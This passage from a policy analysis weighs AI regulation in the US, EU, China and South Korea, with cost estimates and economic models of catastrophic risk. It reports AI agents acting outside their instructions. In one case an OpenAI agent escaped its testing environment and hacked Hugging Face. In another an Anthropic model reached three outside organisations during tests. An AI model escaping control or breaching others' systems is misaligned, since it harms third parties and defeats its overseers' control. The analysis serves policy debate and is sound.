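American law might not have required a report even if the agent had breached an American portal. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state laws generally count an event as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm, such as injury or loss of property. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring or control. A breach that harms nobody could therefore go unreported. When an incident does qualify, the company reports it to state officials, but not necessarily to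 the victim. Aviation and nuclear regulators collect reports of near misses because minor failures can reveal the causes of major ones, but the state AI laws largely do not require such reports.

As with laboratory accidents, outsiders cannot calculate a rate from the 19 cases, because they do not know how many tasks the agents carried out. A company that looks hard for problems and publishes them will also seem worse than one that does neither. But the cases show that agents from a leading developer have repeatedly acted outside their instructions, and that outsiders usually depend on the developer to learn about it.

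The companies also score poorly in outside assessments. In the *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, a panel of experts convened by the Future of Life Institute graded eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of much more capable systems. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, and its grades, now a year old, measure what a company says and does about safety, not how likely its models are to cause harm.

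In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group, dozens of organisations argued that voluntary transparency would keep falling short. They asked for binding government safety standards, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. They also complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. If companies have lost control of models before release, rules that apply only at release come too late to address some of the danger. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, which is evidence of public demand for regulation but does not show how large the risk is.

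### Evidence that the rules are, or could become, too strict

There seems to be no reliable published estimate of what SB 53 or the RAISE Act costs a developer. Disclosure and audits probably cost little. Suppose ten companies each spent an extra $20 million a year on testing, reports and outside auditors, for a total of $200 million. At $14.2 million per death avoided, the spending would be worthwhile if it prevented about 14 expected deaths a year. It would also be worthwhile if it cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 1 in 5,000.

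The delay caused by an approval system could cost far more than its paperwork. Anthropic said it had deployed its withdrawn model to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million of them each lost $10 of value during the 18 days because they had to use worse models, the total loss was $1 billion. At the same rate, holding back a model for 30 days would cost about $1.7 billion, and a 90-day approval would cost $5 billion. To justify the 90 days, the review would have to lower the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by half a percentage point for each model. The $10 figure is a guess, and a review that ran alongside the company's own tests would cause less delay.

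*From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the geopolitical consultancy Stratfor, argues that limits on release could also slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals develop and sell competing models. Foreign customers who lost access to Anthropic's best models overnight now have a reason to keep an alternative. Sudden restrictions cause more of this harm than strict ones, because customers can plan around a known approval date.

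Companies were already complaining about unpredictable policy before the end of June. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some in the industry had come to miss the kind of regulation they faced under President Biden, although many had supported Trump because he promised less of it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes any government checkpoint before release, arguing that later administrations will use it as a political tool. It notes that a centre in the Commerce Department already tests models before release, with the companies' agreement. The treatment of Anthropic supports the institute's fear, but it also shows that an administration can create a checkpoint without a licensing law. A statute with clear limits might leave less room for abuse than the present arrangement.

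Strict rules can also protect large companies from competition. Smith (2024) supported licensing in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* but warned that complicated requirements could keep a few firms dominant. A fixed compliance bill of $20 million would take 4% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, but only 0.04% for one that earns $50 billion. The state laws reduce this problem by exempting smaller developers from most duties. Making every developer wait for approval would worsen it, because a new company with one product earns nothing from that product while it waits.

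Conflicting state laws are so far a weaker objection. A company can satisfy both California and New York by reporting every serious incident within 72 hours, or sooner when lives are in danger. Complying with fifty different state definitions of a frontier model would be harder, which is why sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act wanted uniform national standards (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

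### Models, uses or companies

Definitions cause trouble because legislators have to choose whether a rule applies to models that pass some technical threshold, the uses people make of AI, or the companies that develop it. Lawyers and policy analysts who favour one option usually do so because of the drawbacks of the other two.

If regulation covers how AI is used, a hospital or a bank has to show that its own use is safe, and developers remain free to experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that this can burden developers as much as regulating them directly, because customers who face high compliance costs buy less AI. Regulating use also does little about dangers that arise before anybody uses the model, such as theft of the weights or an agent that misbehaves inside the company that built it.

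Regulating models puts the burden on the few companies that train them, but regulators need a way to tell which models are dangerous. Most proposals count the arithmetic operations used in training, and a common threshold is 10²⁶. Research has not shown that models become dangerous at that threshold. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching the threshold would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. If the price of computing then fell by 30% a year, the same training would cost about $23 million after five years, and the rule would cover many more companies than its drafters intended.

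Capable models can also fall below the threshold. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The small model outperformed many frontier models at coding, yet it almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Such models improve when they use more computing power to answer, which a count of training operations does not include.

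Counting the operations is difficult as well. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, restart a failed training run from an earlier point, or let a model keep learning after release. Legislators have to specify whether the operations in each case count toward the threshold. Two states could decide differently, and companies could arrange their training to stay just below the threshold.

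Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead, chosen by a measure such as yearly spending on AI research or computing. A regulator could then examine everything a developer does, including its security and its internal use of unreleased models. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way because their products change faster than legislators can define them. Ball later joined the White House science office.

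The weakness of this approach is that a small company might build something dangerous cheaply, perhaps by modifying a model that a large company published. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules on models and uses still have a role. Their approach works well while five to ten American firms develop frontier models at enormous expense, but it would become less effective if the cost fell sharply.

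SB 53 sets one threshold for models and another for companies. The company threshold is based on revenue, which leaves a gap. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has nothing to sell yet is exempt from the law's most extensive requirements, even if it trains a frontier model. A threshold based on spending would cover it.

### Three bills on testing before release

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block a dangerous one. None would override stronger state laws, a large change from the ten-year ban on state regulation that Republicans sought in 2025.

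| Proposal | Who tests the model | What it requires before release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Trahan | Independent organisations | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | The government's approval |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Tests before internal or outside use, and compliance with government safety standards |

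Only the MONITOR Act would create full licensing. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the administration already does. It would therefore tighten regulation less than it appears to, and a written procedure could make decisions more predictable. Much would depend on whether the final text set a deadline for the regulator, because losses from delay grow quickly.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, although it has no general requirement for advance approval. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, much as the FDA could object to a new drug before 1962. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to other people, and it would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. Its tests before internal use would address the complaint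 about unreleased models, which a check at release cannot. However, the government would need many more experts than it has. Most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months, although its emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately.

The revised FRONTIER Act would cost companies the least to comply with and leave the most to their judgement. If developers chose and paid their own evaluators, the evaluators would have a reason to be lenient, so the regulator would need to approve or assign them.

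Compulsory independent testing, together with near-miss reports, looks like the next safeguard worth adding. On the rough figures above, it would pay for itself by slightly lowering the risk of a very large disaster, and it would produce the accident data that regulators now lack. A long approval process for every frontier model would require stronger evidence of danger. A short review with a fixed deadline and published criteria would cost less than a long process and be fairer to developers than the letter Anthropic received.

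## The European Union's AI Act

Unlike the United States, the European Union has had a law that covers frontier models since August 2024. The AI Act binds any company that supplies AI in the EU, wherever it is based, and covers everything from exam-marking software to the largest chatbots. Critics who find it excessive usually object to its rules for everyday uses such as hiring, while those who find it too weak often point to its rules for the most capable models.

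### Four sets of rules

- **Banned uses.** European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. A company that breaks these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover.
- **High-risk uses.** These include software that sorts job applications, scores borrowers or controls safety equipment. Suppliers must manage risks, check their data, keep records, allow for human oversight and assess the system against these requirements before selling it.
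- **Transparency.** Chatbots must tell users that they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes need a label.
- **General-purpose models.** Developers must document each model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Models with "systemic risk" carry extra duties.

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. At the chip prices assumed earlier for the American threshold, training a model to the European one costs about $14 million. A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can add a model below it that it considers dangerous. The strictest rules for models therefore depend mainly on how a developer made the model, as Europe's older crop rules do, whereas the high-risk rules depend on what the AI is for.

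### What the digital omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The first eight bans |
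| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the model rules, and most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products, originally due in August 2027 |

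The official reason for the delay, given in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Companies would have had to guess what compliance meant, which is expensive. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) notes that the amendments did not postpone the existing bans or the duties for general-purpose models.

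The omnibus also removed or softened some duties. Machinery will follow its own safety law, to which the Commission must add AI requirements. Employers must help their staff understand AI but need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. Components that only improve convenience or performance no longer count as safety components unless their failure would endanger people or property.

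One provision weakens the delayed rules further. A company that sells a high-risk system before the new deadline can keep selling the same model to private customers without meeting the requirements, until it significantly changes the design. Suppliers therefore have a reason to launch early and avoid significant design changes.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic. She thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. She is right that the main requirements remain, so a company that found them disproportionate in 2026 will probably still find them so in 2027.

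### What a frontier developer has to do

The Act states the duties for models with systemic risk in a few sentences. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025, gives the details. A developer that signs the code and trains a model above the threshold follows these steps.

1. It notifies the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed the threshold or will do so.
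2. Within another four weeks it completes a safety framework, which defines the levels of risk it will accept, and then sends it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model rules.
3. It examines four dangers in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, such as threats to fundamental rights.
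4. It tests the model and normally brings in independent evaluators. It may skip the outsiders if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.
5. It compares the results with its own limits. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards or holds the model back.
6. It sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. In some circumstances it can send an interim version and finish the report up to 15 working days later.
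7. It watches for problems after release and reports serious incidents. The deadline is two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

The AI Office sees the test results and can act on them, but the developer does not have to wait for approval, so this is not licensing. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can demand access to a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in revenue is $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for one violation in California.

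Most leading Western developers signed the code, but Meta refused (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

### The research exemption and the first investigations

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before its release, or to models built solely for scientific research. Without this exemption, a university might need compliance staff to test an idea. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess dangers that arise from development as well as from use.

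Two incidents in the summer of 2026 exposed the conflict between these provisions. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, while lawyers argued that the exemption put testing outside the office's authority.

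Officials may disagree. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, according to people familiar with the matter, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The duty to consider dangers from development supports that reading. The exclusion of real-world tests gives the Commission weaker support, because neither company seems to have intended its model to leave the test environment.

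Whichever side is right about the law, the exemption is too broad for frontier models. It makes sense when an experiment can harm only the experimenter's own computers, but an agent that can break into other companies' systems is dangerous even before anyone sells it. An amendment could require secure testing and incident reports for unreleased models above the threshold and leave other research exempt.

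Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. By 6 December the Commission had only sent questions, and it does not appear to have fined anyone under the model rules. It had started with a much wider group; *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) counted more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia that had received information requests by late August.

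The AI Office may lack the staff to do much with the answers. About 40 of its 140 employees work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Politics could also hold enforcement back. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the Trump administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American business.

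### Estimates of the cost

The high-risk rules have not yet taken effect, so no one has measured their cost. The highest forecast is more than forty times the lowest, and most of the forecasts are based on work from 2021.

In its impact assessment that year, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. A supporting study led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, put the cost at €29,277 a year. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes a range of €23,850 to €40,400 to the Commission without showing the calculation. The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank that usually opposes technology regulation, warned that a small company could pay up to €400,000.

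| Estimate | Cost per system or company | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | €9,000–14,500 | An average system, including verification |
| CEPS, 2021 | €29,277 a year | A company that meets none of the requirements already |
| Range reported by Mills | €23,850–40,400 | "Certain" high-risk systems |
| Center for Data Innovation, 2021 | Up to €400,000 | A company that builds a quality management system from nothing |

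Much of the gap comes from the quality management system, the written procedures a company uses to control its own work. CEPS had estimated that creating one would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it about €71,000 a year. The Center for Data Innovation added the upper figures together. A medical device company already has such a system, but a start-up with ten employees probably doesn't. The omnibus partly addressed this by letting all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified version, previously available only to the very smallest.

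The Center also predicted a total cost of €31 billion over five years. CEPS researchers replied that this estimate applied the cost of high-risk compliance to all AI spending, although only an estimated 5 to 15% of systems would be high-risk. This serious error makes the €31 billion figure too unreliable to use. The €400,000 figure is more believable as an upper limit for an unlucky small firm.

Even at the CEPS figure of €29,277, the same requirements can be worthwhile for a large supplier and excessive for a small one by the marginal test, because the benefit depends on how widely a system is used. For a hiring tool that screens 100,000 applicants a year, the figure comes to 29 cents per applicant. If wrongly rejecting a suitable candidate does €3,000 of harm, the rules pay for themselves by preventing ten such mistakes, or one for every 10,000 applicants. A tool that screens only 500 people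 would have to avoid one for every 50, which is much less likely.

There seems to be no good public estimate of what it costs to comply with the rules for models. The cost is unlikely to be a problem for a company that spends billions on computing. It could matter to a company whose model is just above the threshold, because a bill of $2 million would add a seventh to the cost of training.

### Late products and the Draghi report

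Europeans have often received AI products late. Google's Bard chatbot arrived in the EU in July 2023, about four months after its American and British launch. In 2024 Meta withheld models that handle images, and Apple kept its new AI features off European iPhones until the following spring. These delays began before the AI Act's rules for AI models took effect, though critics sometimes blame the Act for them. Google's delay followed questions from the Irish data-protection regulator, Meta's dispute was chiefly over training on personal data, and Apple cited a competition law.

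The AI Act may also cause delays. Bertuzzi expects some advanced models to reach Europe a few weeks late while companies finish their compliance work. If a wait of about three weeks costs each user $10, the amount guessed earlier for Anthropic's withdrawn models, the delay would cost 50 million Europeans $500 million per model, probably far more than the paperwork. The code allows an interim report, which should shorten the wait.

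Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, criticised European technology law more broadly in a 2024 report for the Commission. He counted around 100 laws on technology and more than 270 regulators of digital networks across the member states. He argued that large foreign companies can afford to work out how these fit together, but European start-ups cannot and may move abroad. He also criticised the AI Act's computing threshold because some leading models had already passed it. In September 2025 he called for a pause in the high-risk rules, much like the one the omnibus later introduced.

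Draghi's argument about overlapping rules is persuasive, but it does not show that regulation caused Europe's weakness in technology. In his report, he also blames scarce venture capital, expensive energy and a divided market, and Europe had fallen behind long before the AI Act.

### What happened after the data-protection law

The best evidence on how a broad European technology law affects innovation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data and to let people see their data and have it deleted. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by the economists Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019.

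The economists found that about a third of apps left the store after the law took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the departing apps had few users, so the missing new ones probably mattered more. To estimate the value of those missing apps, the economists modeled which apps people choose and when developers find it worth launching one. They estimated that, in the long run, the law reduced both app use and consumers' benefit from apps by about a third.

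The loss is so large because nobody can predict which apps will succeed. Suppose a developer can launch an app for €10,000 and has a 2% chance of earning €1 million. The expected revenue is €20,000, so the launch makes sense. If compliance adds €15,000, the total cost rises to €25,000 and the developer gives up. If fifty such developers give up, the public loses, on average, one successful app.

The study's main weakness is that it lacks a clean comparison group. App stores are global and the GDPR applies to most developers with European users, so the economists had to compare the market before and after. Google was also removing poor-quality apps in those years, which could explain some of the departures. Other research is consistent with the study's findings, however. Mert Demirer and colleagues compared European firms with similar American ones and found in 2024 that the GDPR had raised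 the cost of data by about 20%.

The estimate also omits the benefits of privacy. The model infers an app's value from how much people use it, but people often cannot tell what an app does with their data. The disappearance of an app that secretly sold its users' locations would therefore count as a loss. The study shows that the GDPR caused large losses, but not whether the gains in privacy were worth them.

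The AI Act will probably affect fewer products, because most AI systems are neither banned nor high-risk. The effect on high-risk systems could be similar, since a start-up has to pay for compliance before it knows whether anyone wants its product. Regulators should start counting product launches and withdrawals before December 2027 to have a baseline.

### The case that the Act is too weak

The many critics who want stricter rules can point to how much the Act leaves to companies' judgement. Suppliers assess most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves, and only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor. A company can also decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk and so avoid the main requirements. It must record its reasons and register the system, but the omnibus reduced the information it has to register.

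The code of practice lets each developer define how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. Two companies with the same test results could reach opposite decisions and both comply. The AI Office can object, but would usually do so after release. This is a weak safeguard for a model that could help someone start a pandemic. The Act also exempts AI used solely for military purposes or national security.

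Others worry that a focus on catastrophes will draw attention away from everyday harms. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), politicians who had negotiated the Act protested that a draft of the code made it "entirely voluntary" to assess several risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The final code partly met their objection by requiring developers to consider such risks, but it guarantees a full assessment only for the four listed dangers. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Bertuzzi that enforcement "should not be headline-driven".

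The AI Office has so few staff that it has to set priorities. It should concentrate on unreleased frontier models, which almost nobody else in Europe can examine. National regulators and courts can deal with harms such as discrimination by hiring tools under existing equality and data-protection laws. Setting common upper limits on risk and removing the present exceptions to outside testing would fill the largest gaps and burden only a few rich companies.

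### China and South Korea

China is stricter than the EU about releasing a chatbot, and South Korea is more lenient. Since August 2023, companies in China have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator to offer the public generative AI that could influence opinion, which in practice works like licensing. The tests concentrate on forbidden content, and a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of banned questions. Models that a company uses only internally are exempt, so China's rules, like Europe's, leave a gap for unreleased systems. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, broadly resembles the European law, with duties for "high-impact" uses and safety rules for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. But its maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

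## How strict to be when a technology has little accident record

Governments have written rules for advanced AI before anyone could count the accidents those rules prevent. The marginal test requires a probability of disaster, which no one can estimate from a short record. Economists have tried to work out how cautious to be without that probability, while policy researchers have looked to older technologies for guidance.

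### When waiting pays

The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy whose industries can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. Nobody knows at first, and some industries that have switched will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. An industry should switch once this condition holds:

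Extra output this year > μ × λ × η × L

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, and λ is the chance that it happens in a given year if it will eventually happen. η is the chance that the industry cannot switch back, and L is its total present and future loss if it cannot.

In the paper's illustration, μ starts at 20%, a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half the industries that have switched to the new technology get stuck with it. The new technology starts level with the old one but improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one. The table applies these figures to an industry in which a disaster would do yearly damage worth three times the industry's output. It shows gains and losses as percentages of what the industry would produce that year with the old technology.

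| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is coming | Gain from switching | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 96% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 13% | 44% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 27% | 19% |

This industry should wait about 35 years. Less dangerous industries should switch earlier, and the whole economy would take about 40 years.

If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years, because a disaster does more damage as the technology becomes more capable. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters little by comparison. Companies left to themselves would move too fast, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing each industry for the harm it could do to others, or holding back the most dangerous industries while the rest go ahead.

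The argument for such long delays depends on four assumptions.

- **A disaster would do more damage than the technology is worth.** If the damage is smaller, a technology that improves faster should spread faster, though still gradually.
- **Using the technology teaches nothing extra.** In the model, evidence arrives with time, whether or not anybody has switched. If dangers appear only in use, some early use is worthwhile.
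- **Nobody can prevent misuse.** If safeguards can, faster adoption may be best.
- **Switching back is hard.** If every industry could switch back at once, η would be zero and there would be no reason to wait.

For AI, the second assumption is the most doubtful. Developers had to run their agents to learn that they would break into other companies' systems, and a pause would only have postponed the discovery. The economist Joshua Gans concluded in Project Syndicate in 2024 that society should run more small experiments with AI while it can still limit the damage, and find ways to make adoption easier to reverse.

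The model may also be too optimistic about what a safe year shows. It assumes that a new technology has a single hidden danger that stays the same, so every year without an accident is reassuring. But AI developers replace their systems every few months, and a safe year with one system is weak evidence about a more capable successor.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones of Stanford University took the extreme case, in which AI could make everyone much richer or kill everyone. According to Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, society should keep using such an AI as long as:

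δ × v < g

The AI raises consumption by g a year and has a yearly chance δ of ending humanity. The ratio of the value of a year of life to a person's yearly consumption is v. For the average American, these are about $250,000 and $40,000, so v is roughly 6.

If g is 10% and δ is 1%, the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so society should go ahead. But v rises as people get richer, and society should stop when v reaches 10, because the expected loss then equals the gain. If δ is 2% instead, the expected loss is 12% from the start, so society should never go ahead. Jones made up both values of δ to show how the trade-off works.

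How soon v reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of another dollar if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2. With γ at 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen 57% and society has taken a 4% risk of extinction. In the second case, people soon have most of the benefit that money can give them, so running the AI for longer would risk their lives for little gain.

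In a second version of the model, the danger arises only once, when society adopts the AI. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth a year | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth, and half the yearly death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives can justify a larger one because they are the same kind of good as survival, and an extra year of life does not lose value the way an extra dollar does. The last column assumes that AI doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

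These cutoffs are a poor guide to what a government should allow today. They compare adopting AI now with never adopting it, but Jones acknowledges that a society could also wait while researchers reduce the risk. The model also treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and many would disagree. The results are also sensitive to the model's assumptions. When Jones discounted the future much less, the cutoff with longer lives rose above 90%.

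### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumed that companies will develop advanced AI anyway and asked how much is worth spending to make it safer. In his main case, the chance of extinction over ten years is 1%. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

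The figure is so high because standard policy analysis puts such a high value on lives. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than American GDP per head. The calculation excludes future generations.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. Average spending came to 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs the best amount was zero. A rough test shows when it is worth spending anything:

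Effectiveness × years × value of the lives at stake > 1

Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and the value of the lives is measured in years of GDP. The main case gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the extinction risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the result would fall to 0.3, and the money would be better spent elsewhere.

In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said the right amount for the United States to spend on safety is 1% of GDP or more, which is over $310 billion a year. The estimate's weak point is effectiveness, because nobody has measured how much safety a dollar buys, and there may be too few qualified researchers to spend that much well. But the estimate does support modest measures, since testing and audits that cost American developers $200 million a year would be less than a thousandth of Jones's figure.

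### The Collingridge dilemma and permissionless innovation

All these models assume that a government can act on what it learns. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, doubted this in a 1980 book. His argument, known as the Collingridge dilemma, is that society can easily change a technology while it is young but does not yet know what harm it will do. Once the harm is apparent, control "has become costly and slow" because people and companies have come to depend on the technology.

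Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that his remedies get less attention. He wanted societies to keep several alternatives available, choose technologies that tolerate mistakes and prefer many small units to a few huge ones. A hospital could apply this to AI by keeping staff who can read scans without it.

Governments have controlled new technologies better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that they have often done well when the harm arose in a familiar way, as when a new engine emits known pollutants. They have also done well when a few expert organisations run the equipment and build in several layers of protection, as in aviation and nuclear power. (In praising nuclear safety, the article counts only about fifty deaths from the Fukushima evacuation, far fewer than the official count of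 indirect deaths implies.) Governments have struggled with new causes of harm, with risks that depend on how people respond to a technology, and with broad, loosely defined capabilities. Frontier AI has all three problems, though it helps that, as in aviation, a few large companies build the most important products.

Supporters of permissionless innovation think early ignorance is a reason to let people try new technologies by default and have governments deal with harms as they appear, through lawsuits and existing laws. They argue that a regulator who cannot foresee a technology's harms cannot foresee its benefits either, and that early rules may lock in whatever the first companies happened to build. Adam Thierer, the idea's best-known advocate, objects in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) that the Collingridge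 dilemma has a built-in solution, which is to control technologies while they are young.

The internet is the best example for supporters of permissionless innovation. In the 1990s the American government mostly let companies build what they liked, and a 1996 law protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted. The internet grew enormously, and American firms came to dominate it. However, Gans points out in Project Syndicate that many people now worry about social media's effect on children's mental health, and that regulators have no simple remedy because the platforms are everywhere. The American approach also removed much of the liability that permissionless innovation is supposed to rely on.

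Permissionless innovation makes sense when harms are limited and reversible, such as a writing assistant's mistakes, but not when they could be catastrophic. A company worth $100 billion cannot fully compensate the victims of a $1 trillion disaster, so the threat of lawsuits gives it too little reason to be careful. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) likewise found that the best form of regulation depends on how large the potential harm is relative to the benefits.

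### What nuclear history can teach

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. They cover the early years of a powerful technology, international security, treaties and institutions, and domestic safety rules. Critics of the comparison stress that software is harder to track than uranium, that private companies lead AI development, and that governments do not agree on the dangers of AI as they did on those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

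Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful despite their differences, partly because it shows what to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed putting all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the proposal as a way to preserve the American lead, and a proposal that froze today's ranking of AI powers would probably be refused for the same reason. Soviet spies also obtained the main ideas behind the atomic bomb despite strict secrecy. One of the reviewed works concludes that a leading AI developer could not count on having time for safety research just before a breakthrough, since rivals would be close behind.

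Other works treat advanced computer chips as AI's counterpart to uranium, because chips are physical objects that few companies can make. The comparison no longer holds once somebody has trained a model, because a thief can copy the model's weights without removing the originals, whereas stealing plutonium reduces the stock.

The works on domestic safety are the most optimistic. Several recommend that developers show in advance that each risk is below a fixed threshold, as nuclear companies do. Nuclear engineers can use long experience to estimate the chance that a pump fails, but AI developers have no comparable data on models that deceive their testers. A threshold can also turn into a target, as Britain's radiation objectives did. The review collects proposals, and the works on domestic regulation do not show that nuclear-style rules would make AI safer.

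### Would drug-style approval work for AI?

Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard scholar of the FDA, has examined the comparison with medicines in detail. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as compulsory testing plus a regulator's power to refuse approval. The table compares the conditions that make this work for drugs with the conditions in frontier AI.

| What approval needs | Medicines | Frontier AI |
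|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A particular molecule | A model that others can modify after release |
| Harms that tests can measure | Known risks, such as liver damage, in many patients | Harms that testers may not have imagined |
| Little danger before approval | A failed drug stays on the shelf | Thieves could steal an unreleased model |
| Developers the regulator can see | Companies register drugs before human trials | Few companies, whose training runs need large data centres |
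| No easy way round the rules | Doctors and insurers help enforce them | Developers abroad may face weaker rules |

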